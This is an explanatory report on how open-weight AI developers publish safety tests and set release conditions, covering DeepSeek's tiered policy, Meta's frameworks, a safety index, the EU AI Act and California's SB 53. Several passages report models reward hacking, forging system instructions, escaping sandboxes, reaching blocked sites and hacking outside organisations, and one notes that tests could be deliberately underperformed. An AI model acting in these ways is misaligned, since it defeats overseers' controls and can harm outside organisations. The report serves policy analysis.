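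Counting each version separately is useful because a smaller version may refuse less, and someone who downloads it needs a result for that version. But a figure for flagship models alone, or one weighted by downloads, would better show how often people use a model whose developer has published no results. SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank the companies because the companies name and divide their releases differently.

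The 3.6% figure also combines downloadable models with hosted ones, although SemiAnalysis recorded whether each model's weights were available. The firm didn't give a comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but they would also lose credit for smaller versions they didn't test separately. The count therefore shows that Chinese developers publish little, but it doesn't show how much less they publish than their American rivals.

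Only nine of the 31 results were available at or before launch. This may be the most worrying figure for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the weights if a late test goes badly. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding holds however one counts small versions, and it concerns the models where such tests matter most.

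A model may have been tested even if no results are published. Companies launching public AI services in China must give the regulator a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, though much of it concerns whether the service will say things the government forbids, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. CAICT, a state research institute, tested 15 Chinese models but anonymised most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company choosing between those models could learn from the results that serious risks exist, but usually not which models have them.

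### What recent releases report

In 2026, several Chinese developers published accounts of their models misbehaving during training and testing, which is safety information that refusal rates don't capture. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews their technical papers. Most of the incidents involve reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well without doing the task properly. For example, a model working as an agent, carrying out many steps on its own, might search the internet for the answers to its test. To prevent this, developers run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to other systems.

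The table compares what some developers known for open-weight models have published. OpenAI's 2025 release is included as a reference point.

| Model | What the developer published | What it left out or had yet to publish |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Test results for the released model and for a version modified for misuse | A test of that modified version that most outsiders could afford to repeat |
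| Muse Spark Open (Meta, 2026) | A statement that the model met Meta's release thresholds, with results in the model card | The full evaluation report, which Meta promised "soon" |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | An account of agents sometimes crashing its systems in early testing | Whether agents left the sandbox to look for answers |
| DeepSeek's 2026 work | An account of a model reaching the code-sharing site GitHub despite blocked access, trying to forge system instructions and bringing down internal systems | Published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together, as of SemiAnalysis's count |
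| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba, 2026) | A comparison with OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.AI models on attempts to leave a sandbox | Whether the attempts succeeded |
| M3 (MiniMax, 2026) | An account of reward hacking in mathematical proofs and realistic chatbots | Whether similar behaviour led to sandbox escapes |

These results are hard to compare because the companies answered different questions. Meta's main public claim is that its model passed. Readers need to know the test, the score and the passing threshold to judge that claim. Alibaba's comparison comes closest to a conventional experiment because it put several models through the same kind of test. It found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox, and that Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried. But Alibaba was testing its model against competitors' models, so an independent repetition would be more convincing.

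According to Colville, DeepSeek published the most detailed account of misbehaviour. The account is fairly credible because a company gains little by inventing a story in which its own model crashes its systems. But it also puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage, because a customer comparing the documents might conclude that DeepSeek's model is more dangerous than MiniMax's, when the companies may differ only in what they chose to report. If customers and journalists punish candour in this way, developers will have good reason to disclose less.

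None of the Chinese papers Colville reviewed describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident at another organisation, and no outside evaluator has produced evidence of either. But developers would have strong reasons not to volunteer this information. When OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and got into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face disclosed it publicly before OpenAI did.

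Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing the models. In August 2026 the American start-up Frontier Security put Kimi K3 in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to a list of websites, including GitHub. The model went straight to GitHub, a tendency Moonshot hadn't mentioned. But Frontier Security could observe only the finished model, and nobody can work out from its weights how often its agents crashed Moonshot's systems during training or what they were trying to do at the time.

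## Published conditions for releasing weights

A safety test can only prevent a dangerous release if the developer acts on the result. Release conditions commit the developer in advance to doing so. Useful conditions list the dangers that worry the developer, set a threshold for each one, and explain how staff will test the model. They also specify what happens if a model crosses a threshold and who makes the final decision.

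*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the policies of 12 developers, including Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon, which have all released open-weight models. The shared elements it lists include thresholds at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm, and security measures to prevent theft of the weights. These security measures are useful only while the developer withholds the weights.

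Under METR's (2025) template for such policies, a developer compares its test results with a set of risk tiers, then judges whether its safeguards are strong enough for the risk it measured. An open-weight developer can't count its filters and monitoring among those safeguards.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish rules of this kind. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary. Meta and Mistral signed, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a similar domestic pledge. They promised to test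 for severe threats, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for safety.

Signing in Seoul did not reliably predict which developers would publish a framework. Mistral and Z.ai both signed, but neither had published one by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek, which hadn't signed, published its policy six months later.

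### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary of 3 December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng Qian, 2026) describes the summary in detail. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has almost the same list but adds radiological and nuclear risks, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

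In each area, DeepSeek's staff ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do so, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu explains that a model able to deceive people isn't necessarily inclined to. That distinction is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train it to behave differently.

The available safeguards depend on how people access the model, so DeepSeek assesses the downloadable weights separately from its own website and API. In Exame's translation of the policy, DeepSeek writes that the question is usually through which channel and under which conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it. If DeepSeek plans to release a model for download, it must test that model without service-level safeguards.

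This rule addresses the problem with DeepSeek's earlier report on R1, in which the model looked much safer with the hosted service's filter than without it. But a model tested without the filter still has its trained refusals. The rule, as Liu describes it, doesn't require DeepSeek to train those refusals away before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

DeepSeek then puts the model into a tier for each risk area by comparing it with two groups of existing models.

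| Tier | Standing in one risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Compare the remaining risk with its red lines, apply its safeguards strictly, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
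| L3 | Level with or above the leading hosted models | Compare the remaining risk with its red lines, record a safety margin and get the committee's approval |

At L2, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that keep working after release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would qualify, unlike a filter on its website. DeepSeek must also consider, but doesn't have to adopt, a staged release, which might start with hosted access or with a small group of researchers.

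DeepSeek says it won't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. According to Inc. Russia, the company could delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. The ethics committee oversees the policy.

The safety margin at L3 is the distance between the model's remaining risk and the red line. To estimate the risk, staff record each harm's severity and likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, and what the model contributes to the danger on its own and cumulatively. Engineers can design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model's ability to manipulate people. Cheng lists measuring the margin among the industry's unsolved problems. DeepSeek also keeps the record of the margin internally.

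DeepSeek does, however, promise to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. In it, the company must confirm that staff assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas they covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain the release decision. This would be a big change. In September 2025 a source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek was testing its models for severe risks internally, but the company published no results. Anyone will be able to check whether DeepSeek keeps the new promise when it releases its next general-purpose model.

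DeepSeek also says its licences and acceptable use terms cover the harms in the policy. R1's MIT licence contains no such terms, so future models would need a different licence or a separate use policy. DeepSeek will review the whole policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

### A model in three tiers at once

Suppose Harrow Labs adopts DeepSeek's rules for a new model, Harrow-2. Its staff score each model from 0 to 100 on how much it could contribute to harm in each area. Real tests rarely produce a single number, but the scores show how the tiers work.

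| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest hosted model | Harrow-2 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 80 | 62 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 70 | 35 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 60 | 61 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 65 | 45 | L2 |

Harrow-2 is in L2 for loss of control because it matches the strongest open-weight model. For manipulation, it narrowly beats every hosted model, so Harrow can't publish the weights unless it records a safety margin. The model's low score for chemical and biological risks doesn't remove that requirement. If Harrow averaged the four areas, Harrow-2 would score 51, well below the strongest hosted models' average of 69, and the requirement wouldn't apply.

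Harrow may still be able to offer the model on its own website, which needs a separate decision.

Now suppose Harrow can't show a sufficient margin, so its engineers retrain the model until the manipulation score drops to 59. That puts Harrow-2 in L2 for manipulation, where the committee may approve it without a recorded margin. The two points that made the difference could easily be noise in the test. Harrow could also lower the score without changing the model, by trying less hard to bring out its dangerous abilities during testing. The tiers are only as reliable as these tests, and the tests are run by the company that wants to release the model.

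### What Meta, Mistral and others have published

Meta had written rules for stopping a release nearly two years before DeepSeek did. Under its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta would keep a "high risk" model internal until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level, and would stop developing a "critical risk" model. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* describes both rules.

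In April 2026 Meta replaced this with the longer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which defines catastrophic outcomes for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta says the same standards apply whether it releases a model openly, through an API or in closed form, and it promises to publish Safety & Preparedness Reports. A single standard makes sense if it limits the risk that remains after safeguards. It would be too lenient on open releases if Meta assessed them with safeguards that work only on models it hosts, a possibility that DeepSeek's policy rules out more explicitly.

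The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Meta for its detailed analysis of possible threats but criticized it for narrowing the range of risks it covered, not disclosing its thresholds and giving its board no power over deployment. They also found that Meta had weakened its earlier commitment to pause.

Meta's recent releases show how hard it is to tell from outside whether such a framework has any effect. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a hosted model only. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* suggests a commercial reason, since Meta's enormous spending on AI has to pay for itself eventually. By August, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Meta would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and that Mark Zuckerberg presented open models as a way to compete with China. Muse Spark Open followed in October. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's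 AI dominance*, Meta said the model had passed release criteria derived from the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", apparently a newer name or version of the April document.

Meta may have spent those six months making an open release safe, or it may have changed its business strategy. The public record fits a change in strategy at least as well. A developer that withholds weights for commercial reasons can look cautious even if its safety rules did not affect the decision.

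Mistral had published no framework as of June 2026, so it had no public rule for withholding a model. Alibaba hadn't published one either, but it and Tencent have since released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

Chinese developers have also begun asking outsiders to check their models. In November 2026 Tencent had two companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, assess the risks of its Hy4 model before it published the weights, and in September Z.ai worked with Concordia AI on a risk management framework for open-weight models (Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*). Concordia also tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek paid for the test but agreed not to review, change or block the results (Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*). That makes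 the findings more credible than a company's own report, but an outside test of one model doesn't commit the developer to act on the results or to test the next model.

| Rule or practice | Could it stop a release? | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, L3 safety margin | Yes, because the weights stay private unless DeepSeek records a margin | How large the margin must be |
| DeepSeek, L2 committee approval | Yes, if the committee refuses | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
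| DeepSeek, staged release at L2 | No, DeepSeek only has to consider it | Whether to do it at all |
| Meta's 2025 rule on "high risk" models | Yes, until Meta had reduced the risk | What counted as "moderate" |
| Meta's 2026 thresholds | Hard to tell, because reviewers found the thresholds undisclosed | Much of the decision, as far as outsiders can see |
| Tencent's outside tests of Hy4 | Only if Tencent chose to act on the results | What to do about a bad result |

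DeepSeek's L3 rule is the strongest current condition for releasing weights because it makes withholding them the default. If staff disagree or the evidence is unclear, the model should stay private. Determined managers could still get around the rule by accepting a very thin margin, but someone would have to record that decision in writing.

### Is a model safe because others are as dangerous?

DeepSeek's tiers depend on added risk, meaning the danger a new model creates beyond what existing models make possible. If attackers can already download a model better at hacking, withholding a weaker one hardly slows them down, but it deprives researchers and small companies of the benefits. DeepSeek says these include faster research, outside inspection and the ability to keep data on local machines.

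Comparison is also practical because Harrow can run the same hacking test on its own model and the best open-weight one. An absolute limit would require knowing how much real damage a given score leads to, which nobody can estimate well.

DeepSeek is right to group open-weight and hosted models separately. A developer that cited an equally capable hosted model to justify releasing weights would be ignoring the hosted model's filters and account checks. Publishing comparable weights would give attackers the same capabilities without those obstacles, so DeepSeek applies its strictest rules to models at that level.

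The main objection is that the baseline rises each time someone releases a stronger open-weight model. DeepSeek's L2 and L3 releases can raise the baseline, as can releases by companies with no rules, but its L1 releases can't because they must be weaker than a model people can already download. The same objection applies to OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models.

In the Harrow example, Harrow-2's levels could drop without the model becoming any less dangerous. If a careless rival published an open-weight model that scored 65 for cyberattacks, Harrow-2, which scores 62, would immediately drop from L2 to L1 in that area. If another company launched a hosted model that scored 70 for manipulation, Harrow-2 would drop from L3 to L2 in that area and no longer need a recorded margin.

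Red lines are supposed to prevent this, because a level of risk that is unacceptable should stay unacceptable whatever competitors do. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only at L2 and above. Suppose Harrow had set its red line for cyberattacks at 60. Before the rival's release, the analysis would have shown that Harrow-2 exceeded it. After the release, Harrow-2 would be in L1, and DeepSeek would no longer require the analysis. DeepSeek's general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk, or its record of cumulative contribution, might still catch the problem, but only if the ordinary assessment were thorough enough. Requiring a short red-line analysis at every tier would close most of this gap.

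A defender of the added-risk argument could reply that stopping Harrow-2 would achieve little once the rival's model was out. That is reasonable for one release if the two models are interchangeable, but they might not be. If the rival's model needed a data centre and Harrow-2 ran on a laptop, releasing Harrow-2 would give the ability to many more people, even though Harrow-2 scored lower.

The argument is much weaker as a rule for the whole industry, because every developer can cite the others. After DeepSeek released v3.2 with no published safety tests, Transformer warned that if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, American companies could ask, "why not release another?" The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw the same problem in frameworks that let developers relax their rules when competitors don't apply similar ones. Özcan and colleagues would base decisions about openness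 on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety instead of precedent.

A red line that rests on expert judgement, as DeepSeek's mainly do, can also shift, because experts may become more tolerant of a danger after a few years. A published numerical threshold would make such a change visible. A red line that only the company can measure could shift almost as easily as the baseline.

### The AI Safety Index

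The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 index graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Meta and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

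Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in their areas of expertise. They used the American system, in which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0, and applied absolute standards instead of ranking companies against each other. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score.

| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
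|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

No company did well, and the highest score was Anthropic's C+ (2.66). OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which release open-weight models but offer their strongest models as hosted services, scored 2.28 and 2.01.

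Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Its grade only improved from D to D+. The institute credited Meta with a more detailed framework and with paying outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But Meta did worse than Z.ai and Alibaba on current harms, where reviewers mentioned its record on children's safety. Its higher overall rank is therefore due in large part to its documents and testing, so the ranking doesn't simply measure whose products do the least harm.

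Mistral came last in its first appearance in the index. Besides lacking a framework, it had weak results on safety benchmarks, and the institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI. The low grade is well supported, but the exact rank is less certain. Only 0.14 points separate Mistral from DeepSeek, less than half the usual gap between neighbouring grades, and one reviewer's opinion might have reversed the order. Outsiders can't check this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

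The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little of what it does. It also had to assume that official company reports were true. A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing work it was already doing, which is a good incentive, or by writing a better account of inadequate work. Reviewers could also weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, so two of them could disagree about the same evidence for reasons that nobody outside the panel would see.

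Some indicators reflect the institute's own position. It gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that it organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A company might reasonably disagree with the ban and still test its models carefully.

Other indicators are hard for open-weight developers to meet. One covers whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling a model's safeguards. A hosted service can try to do this by controlling who fine-tunes the model and how, but no open-weight developer can do it reliably. Grading companies on this may be fair, since the danger is real, but part of a low grade may reflect the decision to publish weights rather than how carefully the company made it. Companies do get credit in the index for giving outside researchers access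 to their models, which open release does automatically.

DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks is out of date because reviewers graded the company before it had published one. Its new policy names a committee that must approve risky releases, whereas reviewers criticised several larger companies for not making clear who could stop such a release. They also criticised frameworks that lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits. They would probably criticise DeepSeek's for the same reasons, since its safety margin is unquantified and its own staff assess and record it.

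## How regulators and lawmakers respond

A low grade from the Future of Life Institute causes a developer some embarrassment, but a government can demand documents, impose fines or keep a model out of public contracts. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, and an open-weight developer's duties under them depend partly on the licence it chooses.

### What the EU asks of open developers

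The EU's AI Act requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in Europe to keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it to regulators on request. Suppliers must also give documentation to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Suppliers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

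Article 53(2) of the Act lifts both documentation duties for models under a free and open-source licence, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for the exemption: open models support research and innovation, and a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model has already been transparent.

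Transparency is a weak reason to exempt open-weight developers from documentation requirements where safety is concerned, because the documentation would record which tests a developer ran before release and published weights don't. Exempt developers must still publicly describe a model's capabilities and limitations, but they don't have to publish safety test results.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose dangers could significantly affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the Commission can add others. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, whatever the licence. This limit makes sense if openness is a substitute for paperwork, because publishing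 a dangerous model's weights makes it easier to study but no less dangerous.

For many language models, the Commission accepts an estimate of training computation equal to 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments). If Harrow-1 has 70 billion parameters and Harrow trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the exemption is available. With 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.26 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and Harrow would have to meet the full set of duties.

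Computation is only a rough guide to danger. Developers often use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and they don't have to count the computation used to train the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold, though the Commission can still designate it.

The rules also don't cover most people who alter a model after release. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation (2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for the smaller Harrow-1). Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who upload models with the safeguards removed will almost never count as providers. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

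### Which licences count as open

A licence counts as open under the guidelines only if it lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or requires extra licensing above a certain number of users or a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Developers may still include "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and must not unfairly target particular groups of users. Developers can therefore keep the exemption if they add a narrow safety restriction, but they lose it if they set a commercial threshold.

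The Commission names no actual licences in its guidelines, so the table shows how its wording would probably apply.

| Term | Where it appears | Likely effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the copyright notice | MIT licence, used for DeepSeek's R1 | Keeps it |
| Don't exploit or harm minors | BigScience's licence | Keeps it |
| Don't disparage others; don't give medical advice | BigScience's licence | Doubtful, because both bans cover harmless uses |
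| Large companies selling access to the model need a separate agreement | Kimi K3's licence | Loses it |
| No licence for multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | Llama 4 policy | Loses it |

Most of BigScience's 13 restrictions concern serious harm or people's rights, and the guidelines let a developer require others to redistribute a model on the same terms. But a developer who wants to rely on the exemption would be wise to delete the bans on disparagement and medical advice, or narrow them to dangerous cases. The guidelines partly support the position of Muñoz Ferrandis and the other promoters of RAILs, because the Commission accepts in principle that a licence can restrict conduct and still be open.

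Moonshot asks users of Kimi K3 only to obey the law, which is very unlikely to disqualify it from the exemption, but its rule for hosting companies almost certainly disqualifies it. Amazon and Meta set similar thresholds for Ergo and Muse Spark Open, so they would lose the exemption as well. This may make no practical difference for the largest models. If training Kimi K3 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Moonshot would not have been exempt under any licence.

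The Open Source Initiative would reject both BigScience's licence and Moonshot's. The Commission's test gives developers more room to restrict how a model is used than to set revenue conditions, so smaller developers have a modest reason to prefer a short list of forbidden uses to a revenue clause.

The guidelines also complicate using click-to-accept terms to make those uses binding. American courts are more likely to enforce terms that users clicked to accept, and some developers might ask for names and email addresses at the same time. The Commission treats compulsory collection of personal data like a price, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially from it. For security reasons, Harrow could check who was downloading its model, but it could lose the exemption if it added those people to a marketing list.

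The guidelines aren't binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that reads the law differently should expect to defend its reading.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

A developer that isn't exempt can show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, all of which have released open-weight models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list.

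Meta publicly refused to sign the Code, complaining that it restricts innovation and that Europe is heading in the wrong direction (Kroet, 2025). It still hadn't signed on 30 July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). However, the European Commission (2026) lists Meta among the companies that signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

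Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI but must still comply with the AI Act. It has to show its compliance in other ways, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories get simpler supervision, and the Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has kept its commitments under the Code.

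When a developer signs the Code, the public learns less about its safety practices than the regulator does. Mistral signed, but in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from the company. Mistral may have reported more to EU regulators, who keep trade secrets and security information confidential, but customers can't read what it sends only to them.

### The first European enforcement

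On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and fine developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

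The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor models already on the market. The other went to companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data.

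Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, but did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about 10 companies received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

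An open-weight developer would struggle to answer the question about monitoring. Harrow could truthfully say only that it monitors its own website, tested the weights before release, and perhaps reads public reports of misuse.

The Commission's remedies also work better for hosted models. The Commission can ask a developer to recall a model from the market, but a recall wouldn't reach the copies people already have. For an open-weight model, the best time to intervene is before release. The AI Office says it encourages developers to cooperate informally during training, but that depends on their willingness.

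Regulators request information before opening any formal proceedings. The most prominent safety cases so far involve companies' internal tests rather than released weights. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. This uncertainty matters less for a model anyone can download, because it is plainly on the market.

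Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before 2 August 2025. This extra time applies to DeepSeek's R1 but not to OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came out a few days after the cut-off.

### When a false safety claim breaks the law

California has gone further than the EU in holding developers to their own public promises. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 10 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Both thresholds apply whether or not the model's weights are open.

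Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework covers how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems and govern themselves internally. They must also report the results of their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators, which they can do in a detailed model card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Smaller developers of equally large models publish a simpler report and need no framework.

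The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, it also forbids such statements about how they manage that risk or whether they follow their own framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can also face this penalty for breaking its framework. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case.

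SB 53 makes a covered company's promise not to release a dangerous model legally enforceable. California can sue if the company publishes weights that its own framework required it to withhold. DeepSeek's policy is voluntary, so the public can only complain if DeepSeek ignores it.

A careful company could use two limits in California's SB 53. The law exempts a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. This protects honest mistakes, which are common because tests are unreliable, but it also means that the state may need internal records to win a case. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a foreseeable danger of serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, so a false claim that a model refuses to make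 deepfakes would usually fall outside it.

The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. Since a company can be fined for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, it has some reason to promise little. A framework that says staff "will consider" withholding a model is much harder to break than one with a numerical threshold.

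Consumer-protection law can cover safety claims that SB 53 does not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision agreed to an order forbidding it to misrepresent whether the software is biased in these ways.

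The same reasoning could apply to a model card. If Harrow reported 96 refusals out of 100 while its records showed 60, and the insurer chose Harrow-1 because of the reported figure, a regulator would have a reasonably clear case. Offering the model for free probably wouldn't protect Harrow from liability, because the insurer still relied on the claim in a business decision. If Harrow had written only that it was committed to responsible AI, a regulator would have very little to disprove.

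Developers who describe safety in engineering terms take a legal risk that those who use ethical language mostly avoid. This risk makes specific claims more credible, because a company has something to lose if they are false. But it could also encourage company lawyers to replace test results with statements of values. SB 53 counters that incentive by requiring the largest developers to report results, and it would work better if they also had to report results for ordinary harms.

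### China's governance framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework sets out how official experts think about AI risk. The country's most influential AI standards body released version 2.0 in September 2025, and version 3.0 followed in September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says version 2.0 responds to the worldwide spread of open-source models and to models that reason step by step. Version 2.0 kept the Communist Party's emphasis on controlling content and added risks such as AI's effect on jobs.

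The framework offers guidance on recognising and reducing risks, unlike the EU's duties and fines or China's own compulsory safety assessments. DeepSeek published its release conditions about three months after version 3.0. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that officials asked for the conditions.

### The American argument over open weights

US policymakers have debated open weights for years without settling on a rule. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting them, but it didn't rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare what people can do with open models to what they could already do without them, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

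Kimi K3 revived the argument over open models in July 2026 because it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two companies were urging closer scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this could become regulatory capture, in which rules written in the name of safety protect the largest companies from competitors.

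Days later OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that didn't sign. A company can consistently want more scrutiny and oppose a ban, but OpenAI's two positions give very different impressions of how worried it is.

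The letter's signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also say openness makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. To Willison's surprise, they defend distillation, which they call a widely used technique that lawmakers shouldn't confuse with theft. At the time, the administration was considering sanctions against Chinese companies that it accused of using distillation to steal American research.

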